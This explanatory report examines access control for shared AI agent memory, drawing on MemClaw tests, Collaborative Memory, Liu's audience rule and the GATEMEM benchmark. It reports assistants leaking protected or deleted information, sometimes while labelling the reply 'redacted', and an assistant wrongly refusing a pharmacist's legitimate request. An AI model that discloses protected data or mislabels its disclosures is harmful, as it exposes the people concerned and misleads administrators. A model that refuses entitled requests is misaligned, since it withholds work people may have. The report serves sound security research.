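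Delegation gets harder when the support agent passes part of its work to another agent. NIST describes Transaction Tokens, an emerging specification that carries the original authority from agent to agent and narrows it at each step. Tokens should be short-lived, so that a stolen one soon becomes useless. A token that names Ada and the finance agent may expire in minutes, while the sentence the agent saved under it stays in the store for months. The store therefore has to copy both names into the item when it saves the item, because it can't recover them from the token later.

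### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that has more authority than the party it serves and uses that authority at the party's request without checking whether the party is entitled to the result. The support agent becomes one if its key can read everything in the shared store.

Ben asks how to handle Vale's complaint. The agent searches the store for Vale and sends its key. The key is valid and covers every item, so the store returns "Vale pays 60 days late". The agent then advises Ben to be careful about offering a refund, since Vale is slow to pay. Ben has now learned something from the billing database, which he can't open.

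The store followed its only rule and checked the agent's authority, but it should have checked Ben's because the answer was going to him. Ben's question was reasonable, and nobody broke into anything. A dishonest employee could deliberately exploit the same mistake by asking the agent about every customer whose records he isn't allowed to see.

The firm can prevent this by not giving the agent a standing right to read everything. When Ben starts a session, the system issues a token limited to what Ben may read through this agent, and the agent uses it for every search. The agent may still misjudge what Ben is entitled to read, but its searches return only what the token allows.

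This works less well when no user is present. Suppose the support agent prepares a summary of all open complaints every night. It needs its own permissions for that, and it may read notes that Ben can't. The next morning Ben opens the summary. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, written for NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the industry how sensitive the result is once an agent has combined data from several sources, and whether the user may see it. A token can limit what the nightly job reads, but it doesn't determine who may read the summary.

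### Tests of a live memory service

In a June 2026 study, Margalit and colleagues looked for such failures in MemClaw, a commercial memory service. Their test program, ArgusFleet, sent requests to the live service and compared the responses with what the rules allowed. Three of the five researchers work at Caura.ai, and the same group built the service and the test program. They published their logs and reported several unflattering results, but an independent test would carry more weight.

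MemClaw has nested scopes. An item can be visible to one agent, to a fleet, which is a group of agents, or to a whole tenant, which is one customer organization. In the example, the firm would be the tenant, with the finance agents in one fleet and the support agents in another. Each agent also has a trust level. At level 0 it can only read, at level 1 it can write in its own fleet, at level 2 it can read other fleets' items, and at level 3 it can write to other fleets. The researchers state the rule for reading as

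$$w \in r \implies \text{auth}(a, s, G)$$

The result $r$ may include an item $w$ only if the policy $G$ entitles the requesting agent $a$ to see items with $w$'s scope, $s$. Returning even one item without that entitlement is a leak.

The leak test used four fleets of six agents in one tenant. One agent in each fleet wrote two secrets, one for its fleet and one for itself alone. All 24 agents then tried to read all eight secrets, for a total of 192 attempts. The rules allowed 28 of these, because all six agents in a fleet could read the fleet's secret but only the agent that wrote a private secret could read it. The rules prohibited the other 164.

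When the program requested the secrets directly by their identifiers, all 164 forbidden reads succeeded. This is less damning than it looks, because the program used a tenant-wide key, which by design opens everything in the tenant, so the service treated all 24 agents as one caller. The result does show that sharing such a key completely overrides the narrower scopes.

The more serious finding came from a handful of requests made with individual agents' keys. MemClaw identified each caller correctly, and it replaces any agent name written into a request with the name registered to the key. Yet an agent at trust level 1 could fetch an item from another fleet, which requires level 2. The code for direct lookup checked only that the item belonged to the same tenant and ignored the agent's name, fleet and trust level, although all the information needed for the right decision was available.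 Margalit and colleagues class this as a confused deputy.

The operators repaired the lookup the next day, and the researchers tested it again with 96 requests. None of the 36 attempts by level 1 agents to read across fleets succeeded, while all 36 attempts by level 2 agents did, as they should. The service now answers a forbidden request with "not found", so the caller can't learn whether the item exists. With only 36 attempts, the true leak rate could still be as high as about 10%. The evidence for the original gap is also limited to a few dated observations and a reading of the code, since nobody can reproduce the gap on the repaired service.

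Search had a different problem. The program named the searching agent's fleet in each request, and MemClaw was supposed to filter by it, but 72 of the 164 forbidden searches (44%) returned the secret, and 4 of the 28 permitted ones missed it. In 20 of the forbidden searches, the agent belonged to the same fleet as the secret's owner, so filtering by fleet would not have stopped them. That leaves at least 52 searches that returned a secret from another fleet.

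In a separate test of how new memories spread, agents found facts from their own fleet in 117 of 120 attempts, and agents from other fleets found none in 80 attempts. Margalit and colleagues do not explain why search leaked so often in one test and never in the other. The searches that leaked used the tenant-wide key, so they do not show how well search restricts an agent that uses its own key. The published retest covers only direct lookup. A firm considering the service should run the search test itself, with the keys it intends to use.

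### Records of writers, and corrections that never arrived

MemClaw did much better at keeping track of writers. The program built 50 chains of four memories, such as an observation, a hypothesis, a fix and a check, with each memory naming the one it was derived from. It could follow all 50 chains back to the start, and every memory still carried the right writer's name. A typical step took 0.3 seconds. Earlier runs had lost parts of some chains because the program wrote faster than the service's limit of ten items per second.

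The test program supplied the links, so the result shows that MemClaw preserves such records, but not that a working agent would record all its sources. If a finance agent didn't link its sentence to the two invoices, MemClaw would preserve the rest of the chain without that first step.

The last experiment tested how MemClaw handles contradictions. In each of 200 trials, the program wrote two conflicting statements about the same thing, such as two different regions for one server. MemClaw accepted both statements in 90 trials, and each time it correctly marked the older one as outdated. But it rejected 206 of the 400 statements before it could compare them. A duplicate filter runs first and blocks any new item whose text is too similar to an existing one. "X is A" and "X is B" are nearly identical as text, so the filter tends to block the statements that the later check is meant to resolve.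 Some of the rejections came from the test's repetitive wording, and the researchers could not separate the two causes.

The finance agent might try to replace "Vale pays 60 days late" with "Vale pays 6 days late". The agent has the right identity and permission to write, but the filter could discard the correction as a duplicate, and every other agent would keep reading the old figure. Margalit and colleagues suggest checking for contradictions before filtering duplicates, or loosening the duplicate filter for facts stored as structured data.

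### One check on every path

Until the operators fixed the lookup, any agent in the tenant that had an item's identifier could read the item. Identifiers aren't secret, and provenance records spread them. For example, a harmless summary about Vale that the support agent is allowed to read might list the identifier of the billing sentence among its sources. With the faulty lookup, the agent could use that identifier to fetch the sentence itself.

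The same check therefore has to run on every path to a memory. Besides search and lookup, these paths include exports, cached results, activity logs, backups and administrator screens, which different programmers often build at different times. A duplicate filter can also be a path if it compares new text with memories that the writer may not read. The support agent could then submit "Vale pays 60 days late" and learn from the rejection that such a memory exists.

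The safest design puts the access decision in one place that every path must go through, such as a rule inside the database. A new feature that doesn't pass on the caller's identity then fails closed and gets nothing. The OpenID Foundation's AuthZEN specification gives programs a standard way to request a decision from a separate policy service, so search, lookup and export could all send the same request about Ben, his agent and the item. Tests should cover every path with each kind of key, and include requests that should be refused. MemClaw's faulty code would have passed tests that tried only permitted lookups.

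### Where the standards stand

Most work on agent identity builds on OAuth, a standard that lets an application act for a user without receiving the user's password. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to tools and data, uses OAuth as its main method of authorization, according to Booth and colleagues. A memory service that agents reach through MCP can therefore require a valid OAuth token before it answers.

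That token usually permits too much. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a review, finds that MCP and A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, standardize authentication and coarse permissions. Limits on particular operations require other mechanisms. A token might permit the support agent to "read memory", but the store must still check whether the agent may read a particular sentence when working for Ben.

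Several groups are working on finer control. In June the OpenID Foundation (2026) adopted two working drafts, one on authorizing the use of individual MCP tools and one on handling actions that must wait for something like approval or consent. However, in a March response to NIST, the foundation (2026) described a gap between the detailed decisions that people and agents expect from identity systems and what organizations have installed.

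The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth, is receiving proposals faster than it can settle them. In *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, Flanagan (2026) notes two unrelated proposals both called AAuth, a broader effort on managing AI identities, and many other drafts. Flanagan cautions that discussion in the OAuth group does not make a proposal a standard. A firm that builds its memory permissions around one of these drafts may have to rebuild them.

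NIST's general advice is further along than its work on agents. In September NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse, and in October it published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that NIST's February concept paper on agents drew more than 600 formal responses. The concept paper proposes building example systems in NIST's laboratories to show how companies can apply existing standards to their agents. The project would exclude retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) and, at first, outside agents from untrusted sources.

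A firm can already give each agent its own credential and require tokens that name both user and agent, and it has little reason to wait for the drafts. However, these tokens reduce users' privacy. If every search carries Ben's name, the memory service accumulates a record of everything he has asked about. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks what identifying agents means for the people they act for.

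### Upgrades, copies and new owners

The standards mainly concern who is making a request now. Memory also requires deciding whether today's agent is the same one that wrote or received an item last year. Booth and colleagues raise two questions whose answers affect stored memories: whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task, and whether it should be tied to particular hardware, software or an organization.

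Suppose the firm moves the finance agent to a newer model. If the agent's identity depends on its exact software, it loses access to its own notes in the store. If its identity depends on its role, it keeps both its notes and its permissions, but the firm granted those permissions after testing a different model. The new model might be easier to trick or might interpret the old notes differently. A sensible compromise is to keep one lasting identity for the role and record the model version on every item and request. The firm can then withhold risky permissions until it has tested the new version, while the agent keeps access to its memory.

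When the firm starts ten instances of the support agent from one configuration, all ten may carry the same key, and the log can't show which of them read or wrote an item. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) ties a token to a private key, so a thief who steals only the token can't use it. But if someone copies the whole agent, including the private key, the copy passes the check. Each instance therefore needs a new credential when it starts. Whether it should also inherit the original's private memories depends on its job. An extra instance for the same support team probably should, but one that the firm sets up for an outside contractor should not.

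A change of owner is the hardest case, because new credentials don't affect what the agent has already stored. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes a credential that names the agent, its user and the task, and limits time and permissions. The system signs the credential with the owner's private key after a biometric check confirms that the person operating the agent is its owner. *OpenID Connect Agent Identity Claims for Autonomous AI Agents* (Sharif, 2026), an individual's proposal to the IETF, would add ownership information to the identity tokens that agents carry. Both could help a service detect that an agent has a new owner.

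Suppose Ada leaves the firm and Ben takes over her agent. An administrator revokes Ada's tokens and issues new ones in Ben's name, so the agent can no longer query the billing database. The agent's private memory still contains what it learned there, including the sentence about Vale. If the store treats those notes as belonging to the agent, Ben gets access to all of them.

Moving the items one by one isn't necessarily safer. MemClaw requires trust level 3 to reassign a memory to another agent. Reassignment changes the memory's agent field, which the provenance test read as the writer's name. Unless the service keeps the earlier name elsewhere, a reassigned memory will appear to come from its new holder. The store should record writer and owner separately. Before Ben gets the agent, the store should also check each item against what Ben may read.

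## Rules for deciding who may read a memory

To decide whether Ben may read a saved sentence, the firm needs a rule based on how the sentence came about. The rule can depend on whether the reader may use the sentence's sources, or on whether the reader was present when the agent recorded it.

### Permission to use the sources

*Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds on permissions that an organization already manages. Its system keeps one list of the agents each user may invoke and another of the resources, such as databases and search tools, that each agent may use. Both lists can change at any time. Every memory item carries a fixed record of when it was made, for which user, by which agents and from which resources.

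Suppose agent $a$ is serving user $u$ at time $t$. The agent may read item $m$ if

$$\mathcal{A}(m) \subseteq \mathcal{A}(u,t) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathcal{R}(m) \subseteq \mathcal{R}(a,t)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}(m)$ is the set of agents that contributed to the item, and $\mathcal{A}(u,t)$ is the set of agents the user may invoke now. $\mathcal{R}(m)$ is the set of resources behind the item, and $\mathcal{R}(a,t)$ is the set of resources the serving agent may use now. The symbol $\subseteq$ means "is contained in", so the user must be allowed to invoke every contributing agent, and the serving agent must be allowed to use every resource behind the item.

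The finance agent wrote "Vale pays 60 days late" from the billing database. Ben may not invoke the finance agent, and the support agent may not open the billing database, so the item fails both checks. Because the rule uses current permissions, a change to either list takes effect at the next search, and nobody has to edit the stored items.

The rule connects users to resources only through agents. Suppose the firm lets Ben ask the finance agent about refunds. The finance agent wrote the sentence and may use the billing database, so it can now read the sentence while serving him. Ben still can't open the database himself, but the formula doesn't check this. A firm that adopts the rule must either restrict each agent to users who may learn everything it can look up, or add a check on the user's own access.

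The formula also doesn't exclude other users' private notes. Suppose Ada tells the finance agent that she is applying for another job, and the agent saves this. The finance agent is the only contributor and used no database, so the formula makes the note available to every colleague who may invoke that agent. Rezazadeh and colleagues prevent this by giving each user a separate private tier. An agent searches the shared tier and the private tier of the user it is serving, but never another user's private tier.

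Confidentiality then depends on what a model puts in the shared tier. Its instructions are to extract knowledge that would help any user and to remove details specific to one user. A model that followed them might leave out Ada's job search but keep the sentence about Vale's payment habits, since Vale is a customer and not a user. Only the formula would then keep that sentence from Ben.

### The Accenture experiments

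Rezazadeh and colleagues tested the system in three scenarios, all with simulated users and GPT-4o. In the simplest, five users asked questions about 609 news articles, and six agents each searched one subject area, such as sports or business. When half of the questions overlapped between users, sharing memory cut calls to the article collections by up to 61% compared with separate memories. Average accuracy stayed above 90%. Every user had full permissions and could invoke every agent, so the 61% reduction applies to sharing without access restrictions.

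Another scenario added unequal permissions. Four users with different business roles worked on 200 invented projects, and only the strategy director could invoke all four agents. Shared memory again reduced the number of calls. The projects had no correct answers to score against, so the experiment can't show whether the quality of the work suffered.

In the last scenario, five users kept asking the same 100 science questions while the researchers raised the number of user–agent permissions from 5 to 25 and then cut it back to 5. Accuracy rose from 27% to 61% and then fell to 37%. The agents made 0.46 calls per question at the start and 0.06 at the end, probably because many of the answers were already in memory. Stored answers may also explain why accuracy ended higher than it began, although the last five permissions differed from the original five.

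In both the news and the science scenarios, each agent had exactly one resource, so under the rule it could reuse only memories drawn from that resource or from none. Users of the same agent benefited from each other's work, but these tests did not cover sharing between agents with different resources, such as a finance agent and a support agent. As evidence that the system respects permissions, Rezazadeh and colleagues chart which agents and resources each user reached, all of which were permitted. They do not report how many forbidden memory items, if any, entered a context.

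They acknowledge that a few simulated users can't represent a large firm, where roles change quickly and many people work at once. Newer models would probably answer more questions correctly and sort memories into tiers more reliably. The formula does not depend on the model, since ordinary code can evaluate it.

### Presence when the agent recorded the item

Much of what an agent learns comes from conversation rather than from a database. If Ben mentions in a chat that he will be away in June, the agent can't use lists of resources to decide who may hear it later. In *Authorization Before Context*, Liu (2026) proposes labeling each item with its audience, meaning the participants who were present when the agent recorded it.

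Many memory products tag items with a single user instead. The tag "Ben" fits both a remark Ben made to the agent in private and one he made in front of Ada. The agent could then repeat the private remark in a group chat because Ben is in the group. Audience labels distinguish the private remark, labeled {Ben}, from the one Ada heard, labeled {Ada, Ben}.

A longer version of the rule appears in Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, published in September. An item may enter the model's context only if

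$$\exists A \in \text{AuthSets}(m,t): \; V(C) \subseteq A$$

A memory item $m$ may be read in a conversation only if a single audience in $\text{AuthSets}(m,t)$ includes everyone in $V(C)$, the set of people and agents present at the current turn. $\text{AuthSets}(m,t)$ contains the item's original audience and any others that someone has explicitly approved. The item must also be current, which means that nobody has revoked or replaced it or any of its sources.

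Adding people to a conversation can only reduce what the agent may recall. For example, if the agent records a decision in a chat with Ada and Ben, it can bring up the decision later with Ben alone, but not in a meeting that includes Carla, who wasn't in the chat.

If Ada approves sharing the decision with Carla, her approval adds the audience {Ada, Carla}. The agent can then discuss the decision with Ada and Carla, or with Ada and Ben, but it has to withhold it when all three meet, even though each of them may see it in a smaller meeting. Liu chose to accept this restriction because merging the audiences safely would require the software to infer from the content of memories who already knows what, and a wrong inference would leak information.

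When the system can't determine who is present, it treats the conversation as open to anyone, so it may use only public items. It also doesn't save new items from such a conversation. Liu designed the rule for a personal agent with one owner, who belongs to every audience. A firm applying the rule to a shared store would have no such owner.

### The test on 10,000 histories

Liu wrote a program that generated 10,000 histories of conversations among several people, with questions for the agent to answer at the end. The histories included distractors, which are facts of the same kind as the correct answer but about someone else. The audience rule ran in two separately built stores, a flat table and a graph of relationships. None of the 200,000 contexts that these stores assembled contained a forbidden item. Unrestricted retrieval put at least one forbidden item into 82% of its 100,000 contexts.

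Correct code has to produce the zero, because it checks every item before building the context. The test therefore mainly confirms that both stores implement the rule properly. The 82% depends on how many competing facts the generated histories contain. When Liu ran the same methods on questions from three existing benchmarks, which have no such competition between audiences, even unrestricted retrieval exposed nothing. The 82% also counts every item the model could read, whether or not it repeated them in its answers.

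Liu also measured the share of relevant, permitted facts that appeared among the five items retrieved. This measure is more informative because it shows whether the rule keeps the agent from retrieving facts it should. With eight distractors, the averages were as follows.

| Method | Share of permitted facts found |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted retrieval | 0.674 |
| Separate memory for each session | 0.740 |
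| Rank first, take the top 20, then remove forbidden items | 0.972 |
| Audience rule applied before ranking | 0.972 |

Unrestricted retrieval did worst because other people's facts took up some of the five retrieved results. On questions about updated facts, its score fell from 0.974 without distractors to 0.616 with eight, while the audience rule's score stayed at 0.974. On the three benchmarks, all the methods found the same share of facts, so the rule improves recall only where forbidden items compete with permitted ones.

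Keeping memories separate avoided leaks but lost what people had said in their other conversations. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) reports a similar loss in tests of an agent that handles health records for several users. Isolating the users removed 71.4% of the memories that ordinary questions would have retrieved. The paper's proposed system removed 2.0%. It lets users share memories but checks whose authority backs a memory before the agent acts on it.

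Liu did not confirm one hypothesis, that the audience rule would reduce answers that give one person's fact in place of another's, such as Carla's appointment time when the question was about Ben's. The answering model, GPT-5.6 Luna, made this mistake 7 times in 9,984 answers with unrestricted retrieval and never in almost 20,000 answers with the two stores that used the rule. The statistical test chosen in advance could not detect a difference smaller than about 0.17 percentage points, and the observed difference was 0.07 points. A simpler test, added afterwards, did favor the rule. AI models judged the answers that did not match the expected wording exactly, so a few misjudgments could change such a small count.

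The guarantee against leaks also depends on conditions outside the rule. The chat or email service must report the participants correctly, and a program must match each address, account or phone number to the right person. If the program mistakes a stranger's phone number for Ada's, the stranger gets whatever Ada may read. The stored audiences must also be accurate, and every path from memory to the model must run the check, which MemClaw's direct lookup did not do.

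Liu simulated seven kinds of identity fault, such as missing or conflicting evidence about who was present, to measure how much legitimate access cautious policies block. A store that ignored the faults exposed forbidden items on 11 of 13 occasions. Three cautious policies exposed none, but withheld 11 to 27 of the 43 items that people were entitled to see. The least restrictive of the three policies let only the owner see new items until the system had confirmed who else was present.

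In workplace chats, someone who joins a channel after the check has run can often scroll back and read the agent's answer. A firm that relies on the audience rule should therefore count future members as possible viewers, or keep the agent's answers out of the channel's visible history.

### Where the two rules disagree

In the original case, both rules stop Ben from reading the sentence about Vale. He is not allowed to invoke the finance agent, and he was absent when it recorded the sentence for Ada. But the rules give opposite results for someone who is allowed to invoke the agent but was absent, or who was present but is not allowed to invoke it. The table assumes that the sentence is in the shared tier and that nobody has approved additional readers.

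| Situation | Permission rule | Audience rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ben may now invoke the finance agent and asks it about Vale, but he was absent | Admits | Withholds |
| Ben was present, but he may no longer invoke the finance agent | Withholds | Admits |
| Ada asks the finance agent in a channel that Ben also reads; he was absent and has no permission | Admits | Withholds |

Suppose the firm moves Ben to a team that handles payment disputes and gives him access to both the finance agent and the billing database. He can look up Vale's invoices himself, so withholding a sentence about them protects nothing and makes him repeat Ada's work. The permission rule works better here. Under the audience rule, someone would have to approve Ben as a reader of this item and of every other useful note from before he joined.

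A different answer would be better if Ada had told the agent in confidence that she suspects Vale of lying about the damaged delivery, because Ben's new job entitles him to see the invoices but not her suspicion. The finance agent would have recorded both, so the permission rule would release her suspicion to Ben along with the payment record unless the agent had kept the suspicion in Ada's private tier.

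Suppose Ben spent a month in finance and was in the chat when the agent recorded the sentence. He has since returned to support, and an administrator has withdrawn his access to the finance agent. He may remember that Vale pays late, whatever the access rule. But if the support agent can read the sentence, it could give him the exact figure a year later or use it in a letter he asks for. If the firm withdrew his access so that support staff would not use billing data, the permission rule correctly withholds the sentence.

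Liu describes a way to remove a person from every stored audience, though the experiments did not test it. That suits someone who leaves the firm, but removing Ben this way would also cut off his access to all his conversations about support. Revoking the sentence would hide it from Ada as well. The firm could instead remove Ben only from the audiences of items that came from billing. To find those items, it would need the record of sources that the permission rule uses.

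When Ada asks a question in a shared channel, the permission rule checks only her access, because she is the user the agent is serving. Ben can then read the answer even though the rule didn't check his access. The Cloud Security Alliance's *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces Authorization Must Follow the Audience* describes this gap in workplace agents more generally, where agents check permission when they fetch data but not for each person who will see the output.

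A firm could combine the rules according to where an item came from. For facts from a database, it could apply the permission rule to everyone present, not only the person asking, and also check each person's access to the database. For remarks from a conversation, it could apply the audience rule. An item that mixes the two, such as a payment record with Ada's comment on it, would have to pass both tests. Summaries of several items would need further rules. The combination would withhold more than either rule alone, but no experiment has yet measured how much useful memory would be withheld.

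### Checking before ranking

Whichever rule the firm chooses, the store can apply it before or after ranking items by their similarity to the question. Suppose Ben asks the support agent how to settle Vale's complaint, and the store returns at most five items. These are the nine closest matches.

| Rank | Item | Similarity | May Ben read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vale pays 60 days late | 0.91 | No |
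| 2 | Vale has an unpaid invoice from May | 0.88 | No |
| 3 | Vale reported a damaged delivery | 0.86 | Yes |
| 4 | Finance is reviewing Vale's credit limit | 0.84 | No |
| 5 | Vale disputed a late fee | 0.81 | No |
| 6 | Vale prefers to talk by phone | 0.79 | Yes |
| 7 | Support promised Vale a replacement by Friday | 0.77 | Yes |
| 8 | Vale has a new contact person | 0.74 | Yes |
| 9 | Vale's warehouse closes at four | 0.70 | Yes |

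If the store takes the top five items and then removes the forbidden ones, the agent receives only the note about the damaged delivery. If it removes the forbidden items first, the agent receives all five notes that Ben may read, including the promise of a replacement. Ben's permissions are the same in both cases, but if the store filters last, he might offer Vale a refund without knowing that a replacement is on its way.

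Such losses can be much larger in a big store. *flexvec* (2026) reports a search of 240,000 pieces of text for one type of message. The system took the 200 closest matches and then filtered them by type, which left one result, although 3,961 pieces had the right type. The search gave no sign that anything was missing. Filtering by permission after a search can lose results in the same way.

A store can compensate by retrieving more candidates. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, estimate how many it needs from the ratio of items in the index to items the reader may see. If Ben may read 500 of 10,000 items, the ratio is 20, so the store should retrieve about 100 candidates to end up with five he may read. This is only an average, and when the question concerns Vale, billing notes may make up a far larger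 share of the top results than of the store.

This explains why late filtering did as well as early filtering in Liu's experiment. The store ranked 20 candidates, and at most eight of them could be distractors, so enough permitted items always remained. Late filtering works if the store ranks enough extra candidates, but a firm can't know in advance how many forbidden items will match a question.

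Early filtering has drawbacks too. Many search indexes move from one item to similar ones, and they become slower or less accurate when most items are off limits. A separate index for each role avoids this but stores every shared item several times. Han and colleagues propose a compromise that groups items by which roles may read them. They find late filtering more efficient when a reader may see most of the store. *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases* (2026) likewise finds that late filtering is often fast but may return too few results.

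Both orders keep forbidden text from the model, as long as the filter runs before the model receives its context. Late filtering can still reveal that hidden items exist. If Ben's agent asks for five notes about Vale and gets one, Ben can guess that four others matched but are hidden from him. Espiritu and Cash (2026), in *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, found that widely used databases can leak much more. The time a query takes, or the scores of its results, can depend on records that the filter later removes. By combining many queries, they reconstructed entire hidden records. They consider late filtering fundamentally flawed when users can run flexible queries. An attacker who can only send plain-language questions through an agent has less to work with than one who can query the database directly.

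Even when permissions are checked first, hidden items can slightly change the order of the visible ones. In Liu's stores, a forbidden item never takes a permitted item's place in the results. But the ranking formula gives more weight to rare words, based on word counts from the whole store, including items the reader may not see. Keeping separate word counts for each audience would prevent this, but would require more storage and upkeep.

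### Contextual integrity

Both rules concern who receives information, but people also object when the right person gets it for the wrong purpose. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum addressed both objections in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), where she argued that information should move according to the norms of the setting it came from. Under this theory, a patient can tell a doctor about an illness without losing privacy, but the patient's privacy is violated if the same information reaches an employer.

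Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes each flow of information by five features: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information may pass, such as consent, confidentiality or a legal duty to report. Changing any one of the five can make an acceptable flow unacceptable. If Vale is a sole trader, the sentence about late payment is personal information, and the two rules cover its flow to Ben as follows.

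| Feature | In Vale's case | Permission rule | Audience rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Vale | Not covered | Not covered |
| Sender | The finance agent, working for Ada | Partly, through the list of contributing agents | Not covered |
| Recipient | Ben | The user who asks | Everyone present |
| Type of information | Payment history | Roughly, through the source database | Not covered |
| Transmission principle | Only for decisions about credit | Not covered | Not covered |

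Liu acknowledges that the audience rule implements only the part of the theory about recipients. The permission rule adds a rough test of the type of information, because most of what comes from the billing database is about payments. But one database can hold several types. An invoice might contain a note about Vale's illness, which the rule would treat like any other billing record.

Neither rule covers what a memory is used for. Suppose Ada tells Ben, in a chat with the agent, that she missed a deadline because of medical treatment. Months later, Ben asks the agent to help write her performance review. The audience rule allows the agent to use the remark because Ben was present for it, even though Ada made it only to explain the missed deadline. Nissenbaum (2019) is increasingly persuaded that the theory should include use as a further feature, partly because US privacy rules for health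 and finance mention it so often.

Simple rules can be enough in a narrow setting. Nissenbaum gives the example of an access system built for one hospital, where designers can leave some features fixed because the subject is nearly always a patient and there are few kinds of recipient. A store that only the support team uses may be similar. The features that simple rules leave out matter more in a store that finance, support and sales all share, because it combines settings with different norms.

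The firm could add a purpose label to each item and allow the sentence about Vale to be used only for credit decisions. That works when the purpose is clear from the task, such as when a credit-check program queries the memory store. When Ben types a question into a chat, a model may have to infer his purpose from the wording. *GATEMEM* tests assistants on related judgments about what each person may learn.

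## What happens when the model itself must withhold memories

A firm can give the model every memory the search finds, unfiltered, tell it who is asking and what that person may know, and rely on it to withhold the rest. The support agent's context would then contain "Vale pays 60 days late", Ben's question, and an instruction that payment histories are for finance staff only. If this works, the model answers Ben from the other notes and doesn't mention the payments.

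This design is easy to build because nobody has to label stored items. The model can also act on permissions that exist only in conversation. If Ada writes in a chat that Ben may know about Vale's dispute but not the amounts, a model that reads her message can follow that instruction at once. However, confidentiality depends on the model deciding correctly every time.

### A test with many people and one memory

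The closest test to the firm's situation is *GATEMEM*, published in June 2026. It contains 91 invented histories set in hospitals, offices, schools and households. A typical history has 223 messages or events and 13 people, who state facts, revise them, change permissions and ask the assistant to forget things. At 2,218 points across the histories, the assistant must respond to a question asked on behalf of one person. Of these questions, 728 are legitimate, 727 are about information that the person is not allowed to have, and 763 are about information that the assistant was supposed to forget. The assistant is told who is asking and the general access policy, but not which kind of question it is. It can answer fully, answer without the protected details, refuse, or reply that it has no such memory.

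With the whole history in its context, GPT-5.4 properly answered 91.4% of the legitimate medical questions. It disclosed protected information in 10.4% of the access tests and deleted information in 2.3% of the forgetting tests. The benchmark's formula, $U \cdot (1 - A) \cdot (1 - F)$, gives

$$0.914 \times (1 - 0.104) \times (1 - 0.023) \approx 0.80$$

No other combination of model, method and setting scored higher. In the office setting, GPT-5.4 answered almost as many legitimate questions (89.6%), but it leaked in 58 of the 171 access tests (33.9%), and its score fell to 56.5%. According to the benchmark paper, many office requests are plausible. For example, a colleague on a neighboring project has some connection to the matter, but not enough to see the details. Everyday leak rates should be lower, since the access tests consist of attempts to overstep, but Ben's innocent question about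 Vale is close to the kind of request that led to leaks.

### Showing the model less

The designers also tried giving the model only part of the history. Plain retrieval fetched the 20 messages most similar to the question. Policy-aware retrieval first filtered messages using the requester's identity and the access rules. They also tried three dedicated memory systems: A-Mem stores linked notes, Mem0 stores extracted facts, and REMem stores a graph of events. The table gives GPT-5.4's results in percent, using the version of REMem that searches repeatedly.

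| Method | U, medical | U, office | A, medical | A, office | F, medical | F, office | Score, medical | Score, office |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 91.4 | 89.6 | 10.4 | 33.9 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 80.1 | 56.5 |
| Plain retrieval | 64.8 | 74.0 | 25.0 | 29.8 | 7.9 | 9.5 | 44.7 | 47.0 |
| Policy-aware retrieval | 37.1 | 76.0 | 10.9 | 19.9 | 4.0 | 6.3 | 31.8 | 57.0 |
| A-Mem | 65.7 | 79.2 | 24.0 | 31.0 | 6.8 | 11.7 | 46.6 | 48.3 |
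| Mem0 | 38.1 | 40.3 | 28.1 | 16.4 | 5.6 | 14.4 | 25.8 | 28.8 |
| REMem | 56.7 | 59.7 | 28.6 | 28.6 | 9.0 | 6.3 | 36.8 | 40.0 |

In the office setting, policy-aware retrieval greatly reduced leaks and narrowly scored best. In the medical setting, it leaked about as often as the full history and answered far fewer legitimate questions. In one case, the assistant refused to list a patient's current medications for a pharmacist who was entitled to the list. A check with the small model GPT-4o-mini confirmed that policy-aware retrieval led to more of these wrongful refusals than the full history did. The filter evidently removed messages that the model needed and let some protected ones through, so these results don't show how strict exclusion would perform.

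The dedicated memory systems organize facts, but they don't check whether the requester is allowed to see them. A-Mem did about as well as plain retrieval, and the other two did worse.

The designers reported token use and time for GPT-4o-mini only. In the medical setting, the full history took about 4,040 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) and 4 seconds per question. Plain retrieval took 1,550 tokens and 12 seconds, and policy-aware retrieval took 1,150 tokens and 11 seconds. REMem used the fewest tokens, 1,060, but took 123 seconds because the times include building the memory. The full history was the fastest method, but an average history in the benchmark is only about 5,200 tokens, or roughly eight pages. A firm's shared store would soon grow far beyond that, and the firm would have to use some form of retrieval.

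The choice of model mattered as much as the method. With the full history, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored between 67.9% and 71.0% in all four settings. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite answered 88.3% of the legitimate office questions, but it leaked in 69.0% of the access tests and 64.9% of the forgetting tests, so it scored only 9.6%. The designers also tested Llama-4-Maverick, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o-mini. Stronger models than all six are now available.

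### Answers and refusals that reveal the secret

When the designers sorted GPT-4o-mini's medical failures, they found that indirect questions were a bigger problem than blunt requests for forbidden information. In one test, a relative asked whether a patient was the one with dermatology or the one with the "STI chart" (a record of a sexually transmitted infection). With A-Mem, the assistant connected the patient to the STI chart. With REMem, it said the patient was associated with infectious disease, not dermatology. It labeled both replies as redacted, so an administrator who checked only the labels would have missed the leaks.

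Assistants often revealed deleted information when answering yes-or-no questions, where they only had to confirm the asker's guess. In one test, someone asked whether a deleted instruction had been to ask for a certain house manager after 6 p.m. One assistant declined to discuss "the deleted shared-line instruction", which revealed that the instruction involved a shared line, a detail the question had not mentioned.

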